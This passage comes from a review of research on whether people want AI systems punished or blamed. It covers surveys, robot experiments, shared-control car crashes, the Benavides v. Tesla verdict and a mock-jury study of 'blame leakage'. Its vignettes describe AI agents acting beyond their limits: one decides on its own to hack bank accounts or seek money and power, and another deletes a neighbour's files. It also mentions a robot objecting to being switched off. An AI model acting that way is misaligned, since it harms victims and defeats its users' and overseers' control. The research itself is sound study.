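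People who expected punishment to deter the machine wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34), and so did people who expected it to work as retribution (0.28). Expecting punishment to reform the machine was almost unrelated to wanting it (−0.02), even though reform was the only purpose people overall thought punishment would serve. People seem to accept reform as a purpose when a researcher mentions it, but it doesn't explain who wants punishment and who doesn't.

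The comparison with humans is less certain because participants who read about a machine answered the questions about purposes, assets and independence before they rated its punishment, while those who read about a human went straight to the ratings. Thinking first about whether it makes sense to punish a machine may have lowered some people's ratings, or it may have raised them by making the idea seem more normal.

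Participants also wanted to punish the manufacturer, the supervisor and others whom existing law could hold liable, all to a similar degree. They rated each party separately, so they did not have to choose between the machine and its makers. When a human supervised the machine, participants wanted more punishment for the supervisor and less for the other people and companies connected with it. Elish would expect this, because mentioning a supervisor gave participants a person close to the machine to punish. The ratings do not show which of these punishments would leave people feeling that justice had been done if a court imposed it.

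### A robot that admits what it did

People might react differently to a machine that speaks to them. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot told people that it had been inspecting the rails in a coal mine when it saw a runaway train carrying four miners. It could have diverted the train onto a side track, where the train would have killed one miner, but it did nothing and the four died. In one version the robot described this flatly. In the other it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed.

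The researchers showed the robot on video to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people. Another 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone in a room with it while experimenters controlled it remotely.

The people who watched online wanted little punishment for the miners' deaths. On a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum), the Americans averaged 2.64 and the Dutch 2.18. Their ratings of blame were slightly higher, at 3.13 and 2.59. It was also debatable whether leaving the switch alone was wrong, since about two thirds of the Americans and three quarters of the Dutch online group would have done the same.

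The title of Lee and colleagues' paper refers to a different result, about whether people's views of the robot's mind (its ability to think and feel) predicted how much they blamed it or wanted it punished. Online, these views helped predict the desire for punishment but not blame. In the laboratory they predicted neither, and Lee and colleagues conclude that people there were "neither willing to blame nor punish the robot".

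That conclusion doesn't follow. In the laboratory, people's views of the robot's mind did not explain their wish to punish it, but they could have wanted to punish it for other reasons. Some apparently did, because participants whose anger rose during the session wanted more punishment (a correlation of 0.35), as did those whose disgust rose (0.40). Lee and colleagues suggest that people behave more politely when they have met the experimenters and might hesitate to harm the experimenters' property. This is plausible, but their results are not good evidence that people are more punitive online.

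It is also unclear whether people punish a robot less when it seems to have feelings. Lee and colleagues conclude, mainly from the Dutch online data, that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. But in a further analysis of the American data, people who credited the robot with more feeling wanted it punished more. Yam and colleagues (2022) studied robot supervisors that give workers negative feedback, and found that workers retaliated more when the robot seemed more human.

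### The satisfaction gap

Ungless and colleagues worry that people who want a machine punished would not be content to leave that wish unmet, and that punishing the machine would not fully satisfy them either. The wish would matter less if either worry were unfounded. The researchers use "satisfaction gap" for the shortfall between the punishment the public expects after an AI harm and what the law delivers. The gap could open because a court punishes a human when people wanted the machine punished, or punishes the machine in a way that doesn't feel like punishment.

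In 2025, they argued that researchers had barely studied this and set out five groups of open questions:

- Would people count deleting an AI system, or giving it other work, as punishment, and which of the usual aims would it achieve?
- Does people's satisfaction depend on their considered judgements or on their impulses?
- Do people expect different punishments for robots and for software without a body?
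- When people blame an AI system, do they blame its developer less?
- How does humanlike design change the punishment people expect, and does punishing a system make it seem more human?

Ratings in the 2021 survey were nearly identical, which suggests that the difference between robots and software may be small, although Ungless and colleagues cite other studies that did find one. They also describe an experiment in which participants hesitated to switch off a social robot only if it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. If people see no harm in switching off a machine, deleting it is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants it to suffer. If the machine pleaded for its life, deletion might feel more like punishment, but it might also make the people watching feel cruel.

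*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on satisfaction. Yam (2026) lists it as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results are known, so that the journal can't favour striking results. In a pilot study, people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the first main study, people who punished a machine felt less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished a human. The next two studies reproduced only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice" compared with punishing humans.

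This evidence supports Mulligan's view that people can direct a wish for justice at a machine. But she also thought that punishing the machine might be what victims need, and it seems to work less well than punishing a human wrongdoer. That finding replicated only partly, so the shortfall is a tendency that may depend on the kind of case.

Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons for it. Punishment may satisfy people because it communicates with the wrongdoer or because it makes the wrongdoer suffer, and a machine may seem unable to understand or suffer. Research on human wrongdoers makes the first reason credible. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reviews experiments in which people found punishment more satisfying when they heard back from the person they had punished. A chatbot can write a fluent apology, so if hearing back is enough, punishing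 one might satisfy people more than punishing a silent machine. The apology might not help at all if people also need to believe it is sincere.

Dissatisfied people might also take out their frustration on innocent bystanders after punishing a machine, a possibility Eng and Yam tested in a supplementary study. A conference poster by Zhang (2024) suggests that people may become apathetic instead. In an experiment with 499 people, those who had received an unfair share of money from an AI were less likely to punish human wrongdoers afterwards than those who had received one from a human. Zhang's explanation is that they blamed the AI less and therefore felt less need to act against injustice. The harm was only an unfair split of money, though, and someone who has lost their savings or a relative may not become indifferent so easily.

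### Paying to punish a machine

People can rate a machine's punishment without giving anything up, so some researchers have studied whether people will pay to punish one. The classic example is a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, which Ungless and colleagues describe. A computer program gave participants an unfair share of a joint fund. When the participants discovered this, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less too. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

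More recent results suggest that people are willing to punish AI systems, but less so than humans. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. TechRound describes one such game in which 37.5% of people accepted an offer of ten cents from a human, and 49.2% accepted it from a supposed AI. About half therefore rejected the supposed AI's offer, although doing so cost them only ten cents.

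Some players in these games may punish the machine because they dislike ending up with less than the other side, so the games don't prove that people want it to suffer. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) distinguishes this motive from revenge. In Ferdig and Mishra's game, cutting the computer's share would have appealed to players with either motive.

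Some participants may suspect that a person gets the computer's money. If they believe the programmer keeps it, they are punishing the programmer when they pay to reduce it. According to *Social preferences toward humans and machines*, more than 160 studies have looked at how people cooperate with machines, and they differ greatly in what happens to the machine's earnings and in what participants learn about it. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated more strongly when a human received the machine's earnings.

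Players may also be thinking about how they look to others. A 2023 PsyPost article describes an experiment in which participants knew that bots didn't want money but treated them as if they did. People could show others that they were trustworthy by sharing with bots, or by punishing bots that did not cooperate. Rahwan, one of the researchers, called this surprising because "machines do not have emotions or needs". Publicly condemning an AI system might similarly show other people which behaviour one won't accept.

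*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured how much people will pay to punish a person who acts on a machine's bad advice. Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a human or from the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each judge could spend up to 20 points, worth 80 pence, to punish the person who had made the choice, and each point spent took three points from that person.

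Judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. Advice to act selfishly reduced this by about a fifth, to 4.33 points when it came from an AI and 4.35 when it came from a human. Judges held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human but didn't punish them any harder, so ratings of responsibility can be a poor guide to what people will do.

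If the agent in the bank case had proposed breaking into the accounts and the user had agreed, judges like those in Leib and colleagues' experiment might have punished him a little less because the idea was not his. Those judges could not take money from the adviser, so the results can't show whether they would have directed the missing fifth of the punishment at the AI, the company behind it or nobody.

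### Considered answers and impulsive behaviour

Ungless and colleagues suggest that people's considered answers may conflict with their impulses. Respondents to the 2021 survey thought punishment would at best reform the machine, but players in Ferdig and Mishra's game paid to make it worse off. If that conflict is real, officials who rely on surveys could misjudge how people will behave after a disaster.

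The contrast between these two studies is weak evidence for it, though. The survey participants read about something that happened to a stranger, while the players had just been given an unfair deal themselves. The offences were also completely different, and the studies were 17 years apart. Someone could want a military robot reformed and still feel spiteful towards a program that cheats at a game, without any conflict between reflection and impulse.

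A better test would keep the offence the same and vary how hard people think about it. Rehren and Zisman (2022) did this for crimes by humans in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, using a preregistered analysis plan. They tested the theory that people react to a crime with a quick wish for retribution, and consider practical aims such as deterrence only if they stop to think. Their results did not support it. People may react differently to machines, but there is little reason to assume that thinking harder would weaken a wish for retribution against an AI system.

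People do not always act more harshly than they talk. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating the other. Most played against the chatbot GPT-5.2, and some against another participant. When the players could exchange messages, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. They tended to match a human's moves, but they cooperated with the AI whatever it did. The AI rarely cheated first, so they had little reason to be angry with it.

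The answers people give on reflection aren't entirely convincing either. Carlsmith and colleagues found that people agree with almost any justification for punishment, then set sentences according to what they think the offender deserves. In the 2021 survey, belief in reform was also unrelated to how much punishment people wanted. The evidence fits a simpler account, in which many people want something bad to happen to a machine that does wrong, though less than they would want for a person. On this account, they choose reform when a researcher asks what punishment would achieve because it is the one purpose that plausibly works on a machine. If that is right, quietly retraining the bank agent would serve the purpose people endorse but still leave many of them dissatisfied.

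### Testing whether a company or an executive would do

If punishing the machine leaves people dissatisfied, punishing someone connected with it might help. Some evidence from revenge between humans supports this. Scientific American describes experiments in which students whom a partner had wronged could take revenge on other people by making them look at unpleasant images. The students felt more satisfied that justice had been done when those people had closer ties to the partner. By analogy, fining the company that runs an AI agent should satisfy people more than fining an unrelated company, if they see the company as connected to the agent in the way that friends or group members are connected.

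An experiment could test this directly:

1. Participants earn money at a task, and an AI agent takes some of it. A small firm, made up of other participants who share its profits, runs the agent. One of them is the manager who chose to use it.
2. In half of the sessions, the manager saw a warning beforehand that the agent might take people's money. In the other half, nobody at the firm could have known.
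3. The researchers delete the agent, and the participants who lost money rate how far justice has been done.
4. The researchers randomly assign each of these participants to one of five outcomes. The firm loses money, the manager alone loses the same amount, an unrelated firm loses that amount, the participant gets the stolen money back, or nothing more happens.
5. The participants rate justice again, immediately and a week later.

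The important comparison is among people who were still dissatisfied after the agent was deleted. It must include a group for whom nothing more happens, because people who give a very low rating once tend to give a somewhat higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. Without that group, the researchers could mistake this rise for an effect of punishing the manager.

Some people may want a refund more than they want anyone punished. *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) reports five studies with 1,010 people in total. After unfair treatment, people preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender, and when they could compensate the victim in full, punishment was no longer the most popular response.

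The researchers would also have to control what participants hear from whoever pays. If the manager apologised and the firm stayed silent, any extra satisfaction might come from the apology. The simplest solution is for whoever loses money to send the same short message, acknowledging the loss and the reason for the penalty. No one should receive the money, and participants should know this, so that they don't think the university is collecting the fine.

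The experiment would be large but feasible. Five outcomes, each with and without a warning, make ten groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 175 dissatisfied people in each group. If half of the victims were still dissatisfied after the deletion, the experiment would need about 3,500 victims, plus the people who make up the firms. The main 2021 survey had slightly fewer than 3,500 people.

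If fining the manager or the firm increased satisfaction only when the manager had ignored a warning, courts could satisfy many victims by punishing people who deserve it, but Danaher's retribution gap would remain where nobody was at fault. If the fine increased satisfaction just as much without a warning, people would be accepting a scapegoat, and officials would have good reason to distrust the public's satisfaction as a guide to justice. If only the refund helped, the demand for punishment would look more like a demand for money. If nothing helped, no choice of target could close the satisfaction gap.

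Losing a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from losing a relative, so researchers would also need to ask real victims similar questions before and after a verdict or settlement.

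## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine share the task?

When people read about a failure that a human and a machine shared, they blame the human more in some experiments and the machine more in others. Elish's argument that blame falls on whoever was closest to the machine fits only the first result. The researchers often asked different questions. Some had people judge a human and a machine in the same accident, while others told one group about a human and another about a machine that had done the same thing. Their stories also differ in who chose the harmful act, who could have stopped it and who else was involved.

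### Two drivers in one car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested shared control in five studies of hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a monitor, whose job was to watch the main driver and correct any mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine drives and a human monitors it, while in Toyota's Guardian system a human drives and the machine monitors.

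In some of the stories, only the monitor made a mistake, taking over from a main driver who was safely on course and swerving into the pedestrian. In the others, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, although moving into the next lane would have killed nobody. In the early studies, participants used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

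When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver. In the first study, with 786 Americans recruited online, a mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points, and whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports average ratings of 53 for a human who erred alone and 50 for a machine that did. So people are not generally reluctant to blame a machine.

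When both drivers had made a mistake, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. Whether the human was the main driver or the monitor made little consistent difference, so participants were not simply blaming whoever had the last chance to act. In the first study, a machine driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it but 57 when a human did, although it behaved identically. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76, and one with a human monitor scored 60.

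A human's presence therefore protects the machine from blame, as Elish's crumple zone metaphor suggests. The metaphor also implies that the human takes on extra blame, but these results don't establish that, because Awad and colleagues trace the gap to a fall in the machine's blame.

The gap may also be much smaller than 17 points. In the fourth study, 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about the crashes instead of bare summaries, and the gap was 11 points. The fifth study used the same kind of articles with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was 2.6 points. The change of sample is the most likely reason, since earlier participants were online workers, half of them in their early thirties or younger. The human still got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but the subgroups overlap, so these are not 33 separate confirmations. A difference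 of under 3 points out of 100 would also rarely change anyone's mind about who was mainly at fault.

Awad and colleagues nevertheless expect jurors to let carmakers off when a human also made a mistake, which would leave the companies with too little reason to improve their cars. They point out that American manufacturers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries before the 1960s because people blamed drivers for crashes, and that it took regulation to make companies design cars that protect people in a crash. They suggest that shared control may need national safety rules too. The history is a reasonable argument for such rules, but the result from the national sample adds little to it.

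### A machine on its own

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict all this. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. But each car had only one driver, human or automated, and each participant read about only one kind.

The researchers tested whether people consider the difficulty of a situation when they assign blame. Some situations were simple, some were complex, and some were new to the driver, such as crossing the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. A new situation should be harder for a machine, and a complex one that calls for fast calculation should be harder for a human. People blamed drivers less in harder situations. In the second study, average blame per story fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 47 in complex ones.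 But people blamed the machine more than the human in both new and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may seem small, though they think news coverage and conversation would magnify it.

The two sets of results are compatible, because in the shared-control studies, too, a machine got the most blame when no human was there. Participants in Franklin and colleagues' studies also couldn't rate the manufacturer, so anyone who held the company responsible could express that only by blaming the car. Awad and colleagues found that people gave a car and its maker similar ratings, which suggests that many people don't separate them.

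Franklin and colleagues think shared responsibility is an unlikely explanation, because an automated car's designers and manufacturers should take some of the blame away from it. That assumes people subtract those parties' share from the car's score, but they may be adding it. Franklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard of driving. Disappointment doesn't explain the result, since participants expected mistakes from machines slightly more than from humans.

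### Who chose the harmful act

A car that fails to brake has made a mistake, but the agent in the bank case did something that would be a crime if a person did it. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied nearly the same case in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. A man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45.

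Carro and Lagnado then varied who made which decision, with about 160 new participants. When the user told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank, the result reversed, with blame at 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the AI chose the method, the scores were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal. The user only mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself to seek money and power. Blame hardly changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user, though 49 is surprisingly high for someone who had asked for nothing. Blame therefore depended on who chose the harmful means, and who set the goal made little difference.

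In another experiment, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the man did the hacking. Combining the two experiments gives the average blame for a human and for an AI in each role:

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for money, without saying how | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank after such a request | 94 | 74 |
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |

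The human got at least 20 points more blame than the machine in every role, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed a machine slightly more than a human for the same mistake. One possible reason is that people expect more skill from a machine, which is mostly what a crash story tests, and more honesty from a person, which is what a robbery story tests.

The comparison in the table is imperfect because the partner changed along with the role. In one version, a man chose to hack the bank in response to an AI, and in the other they swapped roles. Readers may have thought that a vague suggestion from a computer did not excuse the man at all. Stories with two humans or two AI systems would separate the effect of an agent's own type, human or AI, from the effect of its partner's type. Awad and colleagues included such pairs in their car stories, but Carro and Lagnado did not in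 their bank stories.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) found no sign that a more autonomous machine relieves the humans around it of blame, an impression the bank results could give. In the first experiment, 145 people read about workplace and other accidents, such as a metal rod on a production line going through a worker's shoulder. The stories were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others called it a "machine". Calling it a robot raised the equipment's blame by 0.29 on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on blame for the manager responsible for safety.

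A second experiment replicated the effect on how much people blamed the equipment and suggested a reason for it. People thought robots were more capable of planning and self-control than machines, and those who thought so blamed robots more. They didn't think either had feelings.

In the third experiment, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fired during a raid, after which a girl died of her wounds. People blamed the robot more when it was sophisticated than when it was basic (3.5 against 3.0 out of seven). But blame for the commanding officer was 5.0 in both cases, and blame for the technical operator did not differ significantly (4.7 with the sophisticated robot and 4.9 with the basic one).

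These results probably differ from Carro and Lagnado's because the humans played different parts in the stories. When the AI chose to rob the bank, the user no longer had a criminal plan, so there was less to blame him for. The officer and the operator, however, had the same duties whichever robot they used. Dawtry and Callan's result is less comforting for operators. Their two descriptions of the robot also differed in how closely a human oversaw it, so the operator of the sophisticated robot presumably had less control, but participants made no clear allowance for that.

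### Who else is in the story

In Carro and Lagnado's first experiments, readers could blame only the user or the AI. In a later experiment, readers also learned that the developer had not tested the system properly. The developer got the most blame, at 82, followed by the AI at 68. The user got 36, compared with 50 in the version that left the developer out.

This user had also behaved worse than the earlier one. He had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said users were supposed to supervise it continuously. He is the closest example in these experiments of an overseer who wasn't watching, and people blamed him less than half as much as they blamed the developer. However, the fall of about 14 points is only just statistically significant, and the two versions come from separate experiments with different participants.

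Mentioning the developer did not always reduce the user's blame. In one story, the user ordered the robbery himself, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. The user's blame stayed at 88. The developer got 78, about the same as the developer that had failed to test. Avoiding tests in order to plead ignorance may therefore do little to reduce public blame, although the two stories differ in other ways too.

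Blame fell even more after a change that added no new culprit. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the robbery and a software tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, this description lowered blame for the user from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. A company or a reporter could thus shift blame away from the people involved just by explaining the machinery in more detail.

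People may also look for a human to blame whom the story mentions only in passing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 Americans read about "Jarvis", who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions dry weather led to serious illness in the area, and in others heavy rain prevented any harm.

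Jarvis's knowledge mattered most, and participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm. They even blamed it less than a robot that caused no harm because of lucky weather, whereas people usually blame humans more when harm results. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after real harm people want to find a person who is truly responsible, so they hold back from blaming the robot, but they have less need to find such a person when nothing bad has happened.

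This explanation fits Danaher's view that people want someone who deserves the blame, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between the harmful and the lucky robot was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. The researchers used only one story and did not ask whether participants were thinking of anyone else.

### Harm, explanations and beliefs about machines

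Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, let participants blame several parties. In three studies with 1,153 people, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or decided that a hospital patient was not an urgent case. After an eight-hour wait, the patient either received medication or died. People blamed the AI slightly more when the patient died, whereas Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less when people were harmed. Perhaps people hold back from blaming a machine only when they have no other way to show that they blame a human. Stuart and Kneer's result may also have been a fluke.

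The death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues call the hospital the system's "user", but it applied the system to other people, so it was a deployer, unlike Henry Brown. Blame for the developer depended more on whether the decision was unfair. It rose most when the AI's stated reason for rejecting the applicant, or making the patient wait, was that she was a woman. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since a developer decides how the system reaches its decisions and a deployer decides where it can do damage.

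Overall, people blamed all three parties about as much when the AI gave an ordinary explanation, such as the applicant's lack of experience, as when it gave none. This casts doubt on the hope that explanations from AI systems will make it easier to hold the right human responsible. In an earlier study that Lima and colleagues cite, however, people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. The explanations in Lima and colleagues' own studies were also very short. A long one that revealed who had set a safety threshold, and why, might change how people assign blame.

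People's beliefs about machines predicted how much they blamed the AI far better than anything the AI did. People who wrote that the AI had made the decision, or was to blame, held it about as responsible as the humans, while those who wrote that software cannot be responsible gave it almost no blame. Adding such beliefs to the statistical model raised the share of variation in blame it explained from about 3% to 44%.

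Part of that jump comes from the method, because the researchers inferred participants' beliefs from their explanations of their own ratings. Someone who has just given the AI a zero will naturally write that software can't be blamed. Still, the division resembles the one in Lima's earlier survey on punishment, where many participants seem to have wanted either no punishment for the machine or the maximum. An average score for "the machine" can therefore combine two groups with opposite views, and a study's result may depend on how many people from each group took part.

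### Predicting who gets the blame

None of these experiments includes a person in quite the position of the operator in the bank case, but they give some idea of how people would react.

The agent chose to steal, so the operator should get much less blame than someone who ordered the theft. But the operator also had a duty to step in, which adds to the blame. In the cases where a human and a machine shared the driving, a human who could have prevented the death and didn't was blamed at least as much as the machine. The grocery shopper was blamed much less than the AI, perhaps because supervising it was not his job and the story also included a company whose failing was worse.

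News coverage could then strongly affect whom people blame. A story about an inattentive operator and an agent resembles the crashes in which both drivers failed. If the reporter adds that a manager gave the operator dozens of agents to watch, some of the operator's blame may move to the manager, as some of Henry Brown's apparently moved to the developer. This shift is less certain when the operator has an explicit safety duty. Dawtry and Callan's participants gave both the officer and the operator high ratings, and the study had no version without the officer for comparison.

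### A jury's verdict on Tesla

A jury in Miami had to decide a real case of shared control, with money at stake. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

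In August 2025, the federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It awarded roughly $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

In July 2026, while the case was on appeal, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation, which would be about $129 million. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

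The jury assigned more of the fault to the driver, as Awad and colleagues would predict. When their ratings are converted into shares, the machine's share of the blame is a little over 40% in the first study and about 49% in the national sample, so the jury was harder on the driver than either group was. But McGee was reaching for a phone at 62 miles per hour, a specific failing that the drivers in the experiments didn't have. Without knowing what share he deserved, nobody can tell from the verdict whether the jurors were biased against him.

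Their broader prediction, that juries would let carmakers off, was less accurate. These jurors assigned most of the fault to the driver but still imposed a very large penalty on the company. The two decisions are consistent because percentages of fault compare the parties with each other, while punitive damages reflect how badly a party behaved. We can't infer from the penalty that the jurors wanted Tesla punished more than McGee, since a civil jury can punish only the parties being sued. Awad and colleagues had also acknowledged that expert witnesses and careful instructions might correct jurors' biases, and participants in the experiments had neither.

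### Do operators get too much blame?

Blaming a human more than a machine is not necessarily unfair. If Danaher is right that machines cannot deserve blame, the human in the shared car should score higher, and the machine's score of 57 is the strange result. Whether the operator is treated fairly depends on how their blame compares with that of the people who designed the car or the job.

The evidence on that comparison is mixed. In Awad and colleagues' results, ratings of the car or its maker fell by 16 points when a human was monitoring the same machine, which is a reason for concern. Carro and Lagnado's results point the other way, since people readily blamed a negligent developer more than the user who had wandered off. The experiments support the claim, narrower than Elish's, that a human who shares in the failure draws attention away from the machine and its maker, especially when the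 story includes little about what the maker did wrong.

None of the researchers directly varied how much the operator could have done. The human monitor in the shared car could always have saved the pedestrian, so blaming them was at least partly fair. To test Elish's complaint, researchers would have to give the operator ten seconds to react in one version of a story and half a second in another, and change nothing else. Under Malle and colleagues' Path Model, blame should drop steeply in the half-second version. If it stayed almost as high, people would be blaming operators for harm the operators could not have prevented.

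The same experiment should include an operator who supervises a human trainee, because people may be too harsh on all supervisors, in which case automation would not be the cause. Half of the stories should also mention the manager who decided how many cars or agents one person had to watch, because readers may overlook the operator's lack of control only when nobody tells them who was responsible for it. The researchers would need a large sample of the general public, since the gap that looked clear among online workers nearly vanished in the national survey.

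## Where does blame go when the machine cannot bear it?

The Miami jury divided the fault for the crash between McGee and Tesla. It could not assign any to Autopilot, because American law does not treat software as a legal person. Any jurors who blamed the car itself had to put that blame on McGee or Tesla, and the verdict does not show which they chose. Nguyen and colleagues designed their mock-jury experiment to observe that choice. The experiment is probably the most direct test so far of Danaher's prediction that people who cannot punish a machine will find a substitute.

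### Four cases and three rounds

Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Neither defendant meant any harm. The researchers wrote the facts to imply a rough division of fault.

| Case | What happened | Implied fault (victim / deployer / user) | Verdicts that blamed the AI |
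|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 20 / 0 / 80 | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and fasted on a friend's advice | 50 / 0 / 50 | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced excerpts for strangers | 10 / 45 / 45 | 39.6% |
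| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix his website, and it deleted the files of a neighbour who shared his server | 50 / 25 / 25 | 37.1% |

Participants first divided the fault among the AI, the victim, the deployer and the user. The researchers then removed the AI as an option, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case, mostly in the two cases where the AI had helped cause the loss. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files and gave the company no separate blame. The juror's reason for blaming the AI was that it had not checked with anyone first. Another juror gave the AI 35% but thought it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it to.

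Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day had more self-control or feeling blamed the AI hardly any more than others did. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo found a link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it, but asked about the AI in the story, not AI systems in general.

### Measuring blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it against two reference verdicts that count as having no leakage. In the absolute reference, the deployer takes the AI's entire share and nobody else's changes. In the proportional reference, the AI's share disappears and the other three shares grow in proportion until they total 100.

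Let V₁ and U₁ be the victim's and the user's percentages in the first round, A the AI's percentage, and V₂ and U₂ the percentages in the second round. Then:

Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

Proportional leakage = (V₂ − 100V₁ / (100 − A)) + (U₂ − 100U₁ / (100 − A))

One juror's verdicts on the leaked manuscript show how these work:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
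| First verdict | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute reference | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional reference | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The victim gained 15 points and the user gained 10, so the absolute leakage is 25. Compared with the proportional reference, the victim gained 13.2 points and the user 3.8, so the proportional leakage is about 17.

The absolute leakage exceeds the 15 points the AI originally had because the juror also took 10 points away from the company. If each defendant paid only for its own share, the company would owe the author $30,000, compared with $55,000 under the absolute reference and about $47,000 under the proportional one.

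Two other jurors gave the same first verdict. One then gave the company all of the AI's 15 points. The other changed the shares to 12, 47 and 41, the proportional reference rounded to whole numbers, and wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 (27%) of 95 verdicts, going to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in three. The researchers left two verdicts out of the proportional measure because the AI had been given all the fault, so there was nothing to rescale. They also ignored shifts of less than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

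### Why the two measures differ

The absolute measure suits someone who thinks a company should be responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault. On this view, the deployer escapes responsibility for any part of the AI's share of the blame that is assigned to someone else.

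The proportional measure suits someone who treats the AI as an absent party for whom none of the others is responsible. American courts usually take this approach when a party at fault cannot pay. In a 1983 California case, two parties bore 10% and 40% of the fault and a third was insolvent, so the court raised their shares to 20% and 80%. By this measure, blame leaks only if a juror changes the ratio of blame among the remaining parties.

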